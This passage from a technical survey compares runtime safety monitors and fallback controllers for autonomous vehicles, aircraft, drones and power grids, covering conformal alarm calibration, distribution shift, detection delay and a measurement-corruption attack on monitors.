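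Becker and colleagues require engineers to limit false fault detections to a level that the safety analysis supports. Their list of possible safe states includes stopping in the lane, which engineers might otherwise consider unsafe, because it can be better than continuing at full speed with a faulty system. After a false alarm, however, there is no fault, so stopping in the lane adds danger without any safety benefit.

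Cherenson and colleagues include the fallback's own risk when they decide whether a switch is acceptable. Let ε be the permitted failure probability and f the probability that the fallback fails. They accept a switching time only if the probability of failing to reach the fallback's safe set is at most (ε − f) / (1 − f). With ε = 1% and f = 0.5%, that limit is about 0.5%. If the fallback fails more than 1% of the time, no switching time is acceptable.

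Another option is to use the fallback less often. In *Safe and Resilient Practical Waypoint-following for Autonomous Vehicles*, Lin, Mitsch and colleagues (2022) let a neural-network controller continue when its long-term guarantee lapses. The fallback takes over only when a short-term prediction can no longer rule out a collision. This avoids unnecessary takeovers, but both the guarantee and the prediction assume an accurate model of the vehicle, and position errors from a camera could make both wrong.

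### Several shifts in one run

The table allows for one shift, after which the fallback drives to the end. If the normal controller resumes when the rain stops, each new shower brings another delay and another takeover. For N shifts, the bound becomes

0.010 + N × 0.033,

or 0.175 for five shifts. At 30 shifts it reaches 1 and guarantees nothing.

Handing back control also carries a risk that the formula leaves out. *Representing Differential Inclusions as Monads* (2026) studies controllers that take turns, each certified for a different set of states. A state that is safe for one controller may lie outside the set for which the next is certified, so a handoff can fail even though both certificates are correct. If each handoff fails independently with probability p, the mean number of safe handoffs before the first failure is (1 − p)/p, which is 199 for p = 0.5%. The paper's solution is to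 make all the controllers respect one common constraint. For the car, this means the fallback must bring it into a state for which the normal controller has a valid certificate before handing back control.

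## Control systems with proved detect-then-fallback guarantees

Most of the risk in the four-term bound came from the delay between onset and alarm. In *Closing the Loop on Runtime Monitors with Fallback-Safe MPC*, Sinha, Schmerling and Pavone (2023) designed a controller that removes this term. It keeps a vehicle safe with certainty if the alarm comes no later than the first badly wrong estimate from the camera, and a calibrated monitor limits the probability of a later alarm. Earlier systems also switched to a fallback when a monitor detected unfamiliar images. According to Sinha and colleagues, those systems used fallbacks that were assumed to be safe or were designed for a single task, and had no strong guarantee for the system as a whole.

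### Planning the fallback in advance

The controller uses model predictive control (MPC), which plans a short stretch ahead, carries out the first action and then plans again. The engineers first choose a perception error set, the set of errors that the controller must tolerate. For an aircraft on a runway, it might include sideways errors of up to 1.3 metres. An estimate whose error falls outside the set is a perception fault. Enlarging the set makes the fallback take over less often but makes normal operation more cautious.

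After a fault, the controller can rely only on simpler measurements, such as speed. Sinha and colleagues assume these measurements are always exact, but they don't reveal the vehicle's full state. A drone without its camera, for example, may be able to measure its tilt and speed but not its position. The fallback therefore has to bring the vehicle into a recovery set, where it can stay safe using those measurements alone, despite any disturbance within known limits. For example, a drone that has landed in a field no longer needs to detect obstacles.

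At each step, the planner makes a normal plan and a fallback plan from the current estimate. The fallback plan must keep the vehicle safe and bring it to the recovery set within a fixed number of steps, for every tolerated estimation error and every disturbance within the limits. Both plans start with the same action, so carrying it out leaves the fallback available. If the monitor raises an alarm at the next step, the controller ignores the new estimate and continues the fallback plan from the previous step. The fallback therefore takes effect at the alarm step, one step earlier than in the running example.

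If no alarm comes, the planner can always find a new fallback plan, because it can reuse the rest of the old one and add a step inside the recovery set. Sinha and colleagues repeat this argument for each step to prove that the vehicle stays safe for the whole run, provided the planner found a fallback plan at the start and no fault came before the alarm.

Their drone simulations show why a controller needs to plan its fallback in advance. In one, a drone had to fly across a busy road and could land safely on either side, but not on the road. Their controller slowed down before the road and crossed only when it found a fallback plan that reached the far side. Another controller looked for a fallback only after the camera failed, and the drone came down on the road. Both simulations used a perfect monitor, so they tested only the planning.

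### Calibrating the alarm on the first fault

A real monitor has to infer faults from an anomaly score, which measures how unusual the images look. Sinha and colleagues make no assumption about how closely this score follows the errors. They record runs with known true positions, stop each run at its first fault and keep the anomaly score from that step. In a new run, the monitor raises an alarm if a score is high enough compared with the recorded ones.

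Each recorded run contributes at most one score, so the runs have to be independent of each other, but the images within a run can be correlated. Checking the score at every step doesn't increase the risk of a missed fault, because an extra alarm before the first fault is safe.

For n recorded faults, Sinha and colleagues prove that

P(no alarm by the first fault, given a fault) ≤ δ + 1/(n + 1) + TV.

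The same sum limits the probability that the vehicle violates any safety constraint during the run. (A sentence after the inequality in the paper calls δ + 1/(n + 1) the probability of a timely warning, but it limits the probability of a missed one.)

Engineers set the risk tolerance, δ, to limit how often the monitor may miss a first fault. The term 1/(n + 1) allows for rounding, since the miss probability can only change in steps of that size. This is because, if conditions haven't changed, the score at a new first fault is equally likely to take any of the n + 1 places among the recorded scores. Suppose n is 30 and the engineers want a total limit of 10%. They set δ to 6.8%, and the monitor raises an alarm whenever the score reaches the third-lowest recorded score. The score at a new first fault falls below that level, and the monitor misses the fault, in 3 of 31 cases, or 9.7%.

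The last term is the total variation distance between calibration and deployment in the joint distribution of the vehicle's state, the estimate and the anomaly score at the first fault. More frequent rain doesn't increase this distance if rainy faults look the same as before, but a different mix of faults can. Suppose 90% of the recorded faults came from rain and 10% from snow, and the monitor misses exactly the snow faults, so its miss rate is 10%. If half of all faults in deployment come from snow, the miss rate rises to 50%. The distance is 40 percentage points if the two kinds of fault look completely different, so the bound allows for this increase but no longer gives a useful guarantee.

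Sinha and colleagues set the last term to zero if the mix of environments stays the same and the calibration runs use the same controller, plus a supervisor that knows the true errors and triggers the fallback at the first fault, which also keeps those runs safe. Strictly, the two distributions can still differ, because the comparison includes only deployed runs without an earlier alarm, and these tend to have lower scores. The safety guarantee still holds because a deployed run behaves exactly like a calibration run until the first alarm or fault, so a missed fault can't be more common than a low score at the first fault of a calibration run.

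The same reasoning gives a tighter limit when faults are uncommon, because a violation requires both a fault and a missed alarm. If a third of runs contain a fault, a 10% limit on missed faults keeps the probability of a violation in any one run at or below 3.3%.

Because only the first fault matters, the bound has no term that grows with the number of checks in a run. *Generator-Independent Runtime Assurance under Partial Observation* (2026) instead gives each step its own risk limit. At every step, a verifier classifies actions as safe or not, and the fallback has to take over while all the verifier's earlier verdicts were correct. By the union bound, the probability of a violation is at most the sum of the steps' limits plus the remaining risk of a certificate made at design time.

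### What the guarantee costs

The engineers need examples of the faults in advance. The term 1/(n + 1) alone must be below the total limit r, so they need more than 1/r − 1 recorded faults. That means at least 20 for a limit of 5% and at least 100 for a limit of 1%. With fewer, the monitor raises an alarm at every step. If one run in 1,000 contains a fault, collecting 20 faults takes about 20,000 runs. Staging the faults is quicker, but then the mix of staged faults has to match the real mix.

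The anomaly score must also be very informative, because the monitor can't wait for more evidence once a fault has occurred. Suppose the first fault in the running example comes at the onset, when the scores' mean moves from 0 to 1. To catch 95% of first faults, the monitor would have to raise an alarm at any score above −0.645, but 74% of dry-road scores are above that and would cause false alarms. Keeping the same detection rate with a 1% chance of a false alarm in 10,000 steps would require the mean to move by 6.4 standard deviations.

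The anomaly score can depend on all images so far, so it could be a CUSUM total. A running total helps if the images start to change well before the estimates become faulty, because the alarm may then come many steps after the rain starts and still be in time for the first fault.

Fallback-Safe MPC's theorem guarantees detection but doesn't limit false alarms, so the paper relies on experiments for the false-alarm rate. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (2026) monitors whether a function used in a safety proof keeps decreasing on average, as the proof requires. It limits the probability of any false alarm across all its checks, but the evidence for how well it detects real problems comes from experiments.

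### The taxiing experiment

Sinha and colleagues tested their method in a flight simulator, with an aircraft taxiing along a runway at about 5 metres per second. They trained a neural network on 40,000 images, all from clear mornings, to estimate the aircraft's heading and its distance from the centre line. In an initial test without a monitor, rain began after 20 seconds and all 20 simulated aircraft ran off the runway.

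In the main experiment, a third of the runs included darkness, rain, snow or image damage such as blur. The disturbance began after 13 to 19 seconds and grew for another five seconds, so the images could look unusual before the first fault. The anomaly score came from an autoencoder, a network that compresses and reconstructs images. It was trained on images from clear mornings, so a poor reconstruction suggested unfamiliar conditions. A fault was an error of more than 1.3 metres in position or 7 degrees in heading, and the fallback was to brake to a stop.

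The calibration used 100 runs, about 33 of them with bad weather, and the test used 900. The rate of missed faults stayed within its limit at every setting. Even with the limit at 5%, the rate of false alarms was close to zero. With the limit at 10%, no aircraft left the runway. A missed fault didn't necessarily take an aircraft off the runway, because the runway extended 6 metres on each side of the centre line.

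Over 80% of the runs that the fallback interrupted would otherwise have ended in failure. In the rest, stopping was unnecessary, although the estimate may well have been faulty. The fallback stays in control until the run ends because the method has no procedure for returning to normal operation.

The method needs little calibration data because its guarantee depends on the number of recorded faults, not the size of the neural network. In this experiment, 100 runs were enough to calibrate a monitor for a network trained on 40,000 images. But the test weather came from the same mix as the calibration weather, so the experiment didn't test how much protection remains when new kinds of fault appear.

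### Alarms before the point of no return

The same calibration method works for any moment that engineers can identify in recorded runs. Feldman, Harp and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing*, use the moment 0.25 seconds before a violation. Their monitor warns test pilots during manoeuvres in aircraft whose exact behaviour is uncertain. In their example, a violation is a sideways acceleration of at least 0.5 g.

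The monitor predicts the aircraft's state 0.25 seconds ahead from the last three observations, then checks whether the prediction is closer to states from safe simulated flights or to states from unsafe ones. Feldman and colleagues set the alert threshold using 50 simulated flights that became unsafe. Among flights that would become unsafe, the probability that the monitor has not alerted by 0.25 seconds before the violation is at most a chosen ε. With 50 flights, the smallest useful ε is about 2%.

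In tests on 500 simulated flights, the miss rate stayed within the limit. A simpler monitor, which compared the predicted acceleration directly with the permitted one, caused fewer unnecessary alerts. Feldman and colleagues designed theirs for safety rules too complex to check during a flight.

This guarantee assumes no distribution shift, meaning that the real aircraft's characteristics come from the same distribution as the simulated ones. It also covers only the alert, because Feldman and colleagues don't prove that a pilot can abort the manoeuvre within 0.25 seconds.

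Ideally, engineers would calibrate the alarm on the last moment at which the fallback still works. *RESCUE* (2026) estimates this moment for robots whose controllers turn images and instructions into actions. When the robots continued without intervention, every real monitor tested raised its alarm after that moment in more than half of the episodes where both times were defined. Recovery often became impossible early in an episode, so late alarms don't necessarily mean that the monitors were slow. False-alarm settings also transferred poorly. One monitor set for a 5% false-alarm rate had a rate of 26.5% in the tests.

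### Designs that allow a delay

As in the lorry example, a monitor that needs several steps of evidence can still support a guarantee if the vehicle has enough room. *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a review of backup planning, warns that after the monitor detects a failure, the planner may not have time to find a new safe path with degraded information. Fallback-Safe MPC avoids that problem because its fallback plan already exists.

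One way to allow for a delay in detection is to set how many monitoring errors a vehicle can tolerate. In *Automating Recoverability Proofs for Cyber-Physical Systems with Runtime Assurance Architectures*, a vehicle in the safest class of states can misjudge its risk for two monitoring cycles without breaking a minimum-distance rule. The limit is one cycle in the next class and zero in the riskiest. These limits hold with certainty, but engineers still have to show that the monitor won't be wrong for longer. For a statistical monitor, that requires a bound on the probability of a late alarm.

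In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Kaczmarek combines the two parts in a single probability, according to Al-Eryani (2026). Kaczmarek bounds the risk of failure over a finite run using measured rates of missed and false alarms and the measured distribution of detection delays. Unlike the theorem for Fallback-Safe MPC, the bound allows delays greater than zero. Al-Eryani, who studies learned controllers for mobile networks, also counts the age of the monitor's information as part of the delay. If the monitor needs L samples to work out the state, its result describes the state L − 1 steps ago.

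Fallback-Safe MPC could be extended in a similar way, although Sinha and colleagues don't do this. If the planner kept the fallback available through ten steps of arbitrary commands, engineers could calibrate the alarm on scores from ten steps after the first fault, when the monitor has more evidence. The calibration runs would have to continue for those ten steps, and the vehicle would have to drive more cautiously in normal operation because it would need more room.

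### A monitor that adapts to any shift

The designs so far assume that new faults, flights or monitor errors resemble earlier ones. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios* (Lin, Dutta and colleagues, 2025) describes a monitor that makes no assumption about the shift. It predicts a vehicle's path over the next five steps and calculates the smallest margin by which the vehicle's distance from any obstacle will exceed the required gap. It raises an alarm if this predicted margin is smaller than a correction for prediction error. Adaptive conformal inference increases the correction when past predictions were too optimistic.

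As with the adaptive margins described earlier, the guarantee covers only an average over time. With the settings used in the experiments, the expected number of steps on which the correction is too small is at most 0.1T + 21 over T steps, or 41 over 200 steps. For 23 steps or fewer, this bound is larger than the number of steps, so it guarantees nothing about a ten-step period after a shift.

The guarantee can hold on average while the monitor misses many violations. In one test, a small simulated race car lost 5 of its 21 laser distance measurements. The corrections were large enough at the guaranteed rate, but the monitor predicted only 56% of the violations. Lin and colleagues then trained additional path predictors on cases with large errors. This raised the share of violations predicted to 94% but lowered the share of correct alarms from 92% to 76%. The warnings came an average of 4.75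 steps ahead, out of a possible five.

The guarantee assumes that the monitor receives exact information about the vehicle's state and the obstacles, including at the time of the prediction. The lost laser measurements didn't break this assumption because they affected the car's controller but not the monitor, but a camera that misjudges distances would break it. The guarantee also doesn't cover what happens after an alarm, because the paper includes no fallback.

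### A fallback that takes over by default

Cherenson and colleagues' controller needs no alarm because it accounts for every shift within a fixed radius, which limits how far each disturbance can move. At each step, the controller checks up to 50 candidate times for switching to the fallback. For each candidate, it bounds the worst-case failure probability by simulating 1,000 trajectories under the old distribution. It then chooses the latest time with an acceptable bound.

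If no new switching time is acceptable, the controller keeps the previous one. The fallback takes over at that time unless a later check postpones it. The controller doesn't use evidence of a shift to make this decision, so detection delay can't weaken the guarantee. However, if the shift is larger than the engineers assumed, the guarantee fails and the method gives no warning.

In simulations of a vehicle avoiding two obstacles, this controller was safe from 24 of 25 starting states, compared with 4 for an earlier version that didn't allow for the shift. The new version took about 20 milliseconds per step, so it could run in real time. In simulations of a racing car, under noise that differed from the controller's model, it raised the share of half-laps completed safely from 76% to 92%. Cherenson and colleagues designed the racing car's fallback by hand and didn't verify that it met the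 theorem's conditions.

The guarantee applies to each check separately, so covering a whole run takes far more simulation. With 50 switching times and 90% confidence, the 1,000 trajectories can only limit the failure probability to about 0.6% per check, even if none of them fails. To keep the total for 10,000 checks to 1% by the union bound, the limit per check would have to be one in a million, which would take more than six million simulated trajectories for every switching time.

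### New evidence for every decision

Another way to handle an unknown shift is to check a random sample of cases before each decision. *Audited Selective Verification for Risk-Controlled N-1 Thermal Contingency Screening under Deployment Shift* (Manoharan, 2026) does this for power grids. Grid operators need to know whether losing any single line would overload another. Fully calculating the effect of every possible loss is slow, so they use a fast approximation to decide which calculations to skip. The approximation can fail when a new controller runs the grid in unfamiliar conditions.

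For each new operating point, the method fully checks a random sample of the possible line losses. It uses the results to find how many of the others it can skip while keeping the share of overloads among the skipped cases below a limit, such as 15%, and then fully checks the rest. The proof treats the grid's current condition as fixed and only the choice of sample as random, so it needs no assumption about how conditions have changed or how accurate the approximation is. A poor approximation increases the number of full calculations but doesn't weaken the guarantee.

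Manoharan tested this on a model grid with 1,354 nodes after a shift. Of the cases that a standard screen without audits skipped, 34% would have caused overloads. With a threshold calibrated on old data, the figure was 67%. With audits, it was 1.1%, and the screening took 47% of the work of checking every case. An adaptive threshold didn't solve the problem on this grid either. The approximation had rated most of the dangerous cases as completely safe, so no threshold could separate them from the safe ones, and the rate stayed at about 50%.

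The guarantee has to hold in at least 90% of decision periods, and it did on all three test grids. On a grid with 118 nodes, overloads made up more than 15% of the unchecked cases in 5.8% of 1,360 test periods. On the two larger grids, they never exceeded 15%.

A 15% limit with 90% confidence requires at least 15 sampled cases from the set to be skipped, none of them with an overload. For the limit to hold in all of 10,000 periods with the same confidence, each period needs at least 71. Even for a single period, a 1% limit requires 230 sampled cases and a one-in-a-million limit requires 2.3 million, so audits suit systems that can tolerate a modest violation rate.

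Each certificate covers only the period its sample came from, so it can't become stale. This works because the operator can calculate the true answer before acting. A car that checks some distances with a second sensor learns the true distances only as it drives, so it would have to apply each audit to the next stretch of road. If rain began just after an audit, the car would keep using the old certificate until the next audit. With an audit every 100 steps, the monitor could go up to 99 steps without new evidence.

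### How the guarantees compare

| Design | Assumption about the shift | Delay allowed | What the guarantee limits | Horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fallback-Safe MPC | first faults resemble recorded ones | none after the first fault | probability of any violation | one run |
| Flight monitor | no shift from the simulated aircraft | alert at least 0.25 s before a violation | probability of a late alert if the flight becomes unsafe | one manoeuvre |
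| Adaptive monitor | none | no limit on delay | average rate of overoptimistic predictions | long run |
| Fallback by default | no disturbance moves further than a known distance | no alarm needed | probability of failure after a check | each check separately |
| Grid audits | none | no alarm needed | share of overloads among skipped cases | one decision period |
| Kaczmarek's bound | measured error rates and delays still apply | yes | probability of failure | finite run |

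The two designs that make no assumption about the shift limit a rate or a share, not the probability that a vehicle ever leaves its safe set. Fallback-Safe MPC and Kaczmarek's bound limit the probability of failure over a run, but only if the monitor performs after a shift as it did in earlier tests.

An attacker can break that condition. Al-Eryani considers one who controls q of the monitor's measurements. Suppose a safe state and an unsafe state differ in only 2q measurements. In the safe state, the attacker changes half of these to their unsafe values, and in the unsafe state changes the other half to their safe values. The monitor then receives identical data in both cases, so it must either interrupt safe operation or miss the danger. Error rates measured under ordinary faults don't predict how the monitor will perform under this attack.

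Al-Eryani proves that, without measurement noise, a monitor that never interrupts the learned controller inside a chosen region can guarantee safety only if the measurements left after removing any 2q still reveal whether the system is safe. If they don't, a monitor can still keep the system safe by reacting to every state that fits the data, but an attacker can then make it interrupt safe operation near the boundary. Trusted sensors can relax the condition on the measurements. In one mobile-network example, adding measurements that the attacker couldn't influence, three in all, raised the number of compromised measurements the monitor could tolerate from two to six.
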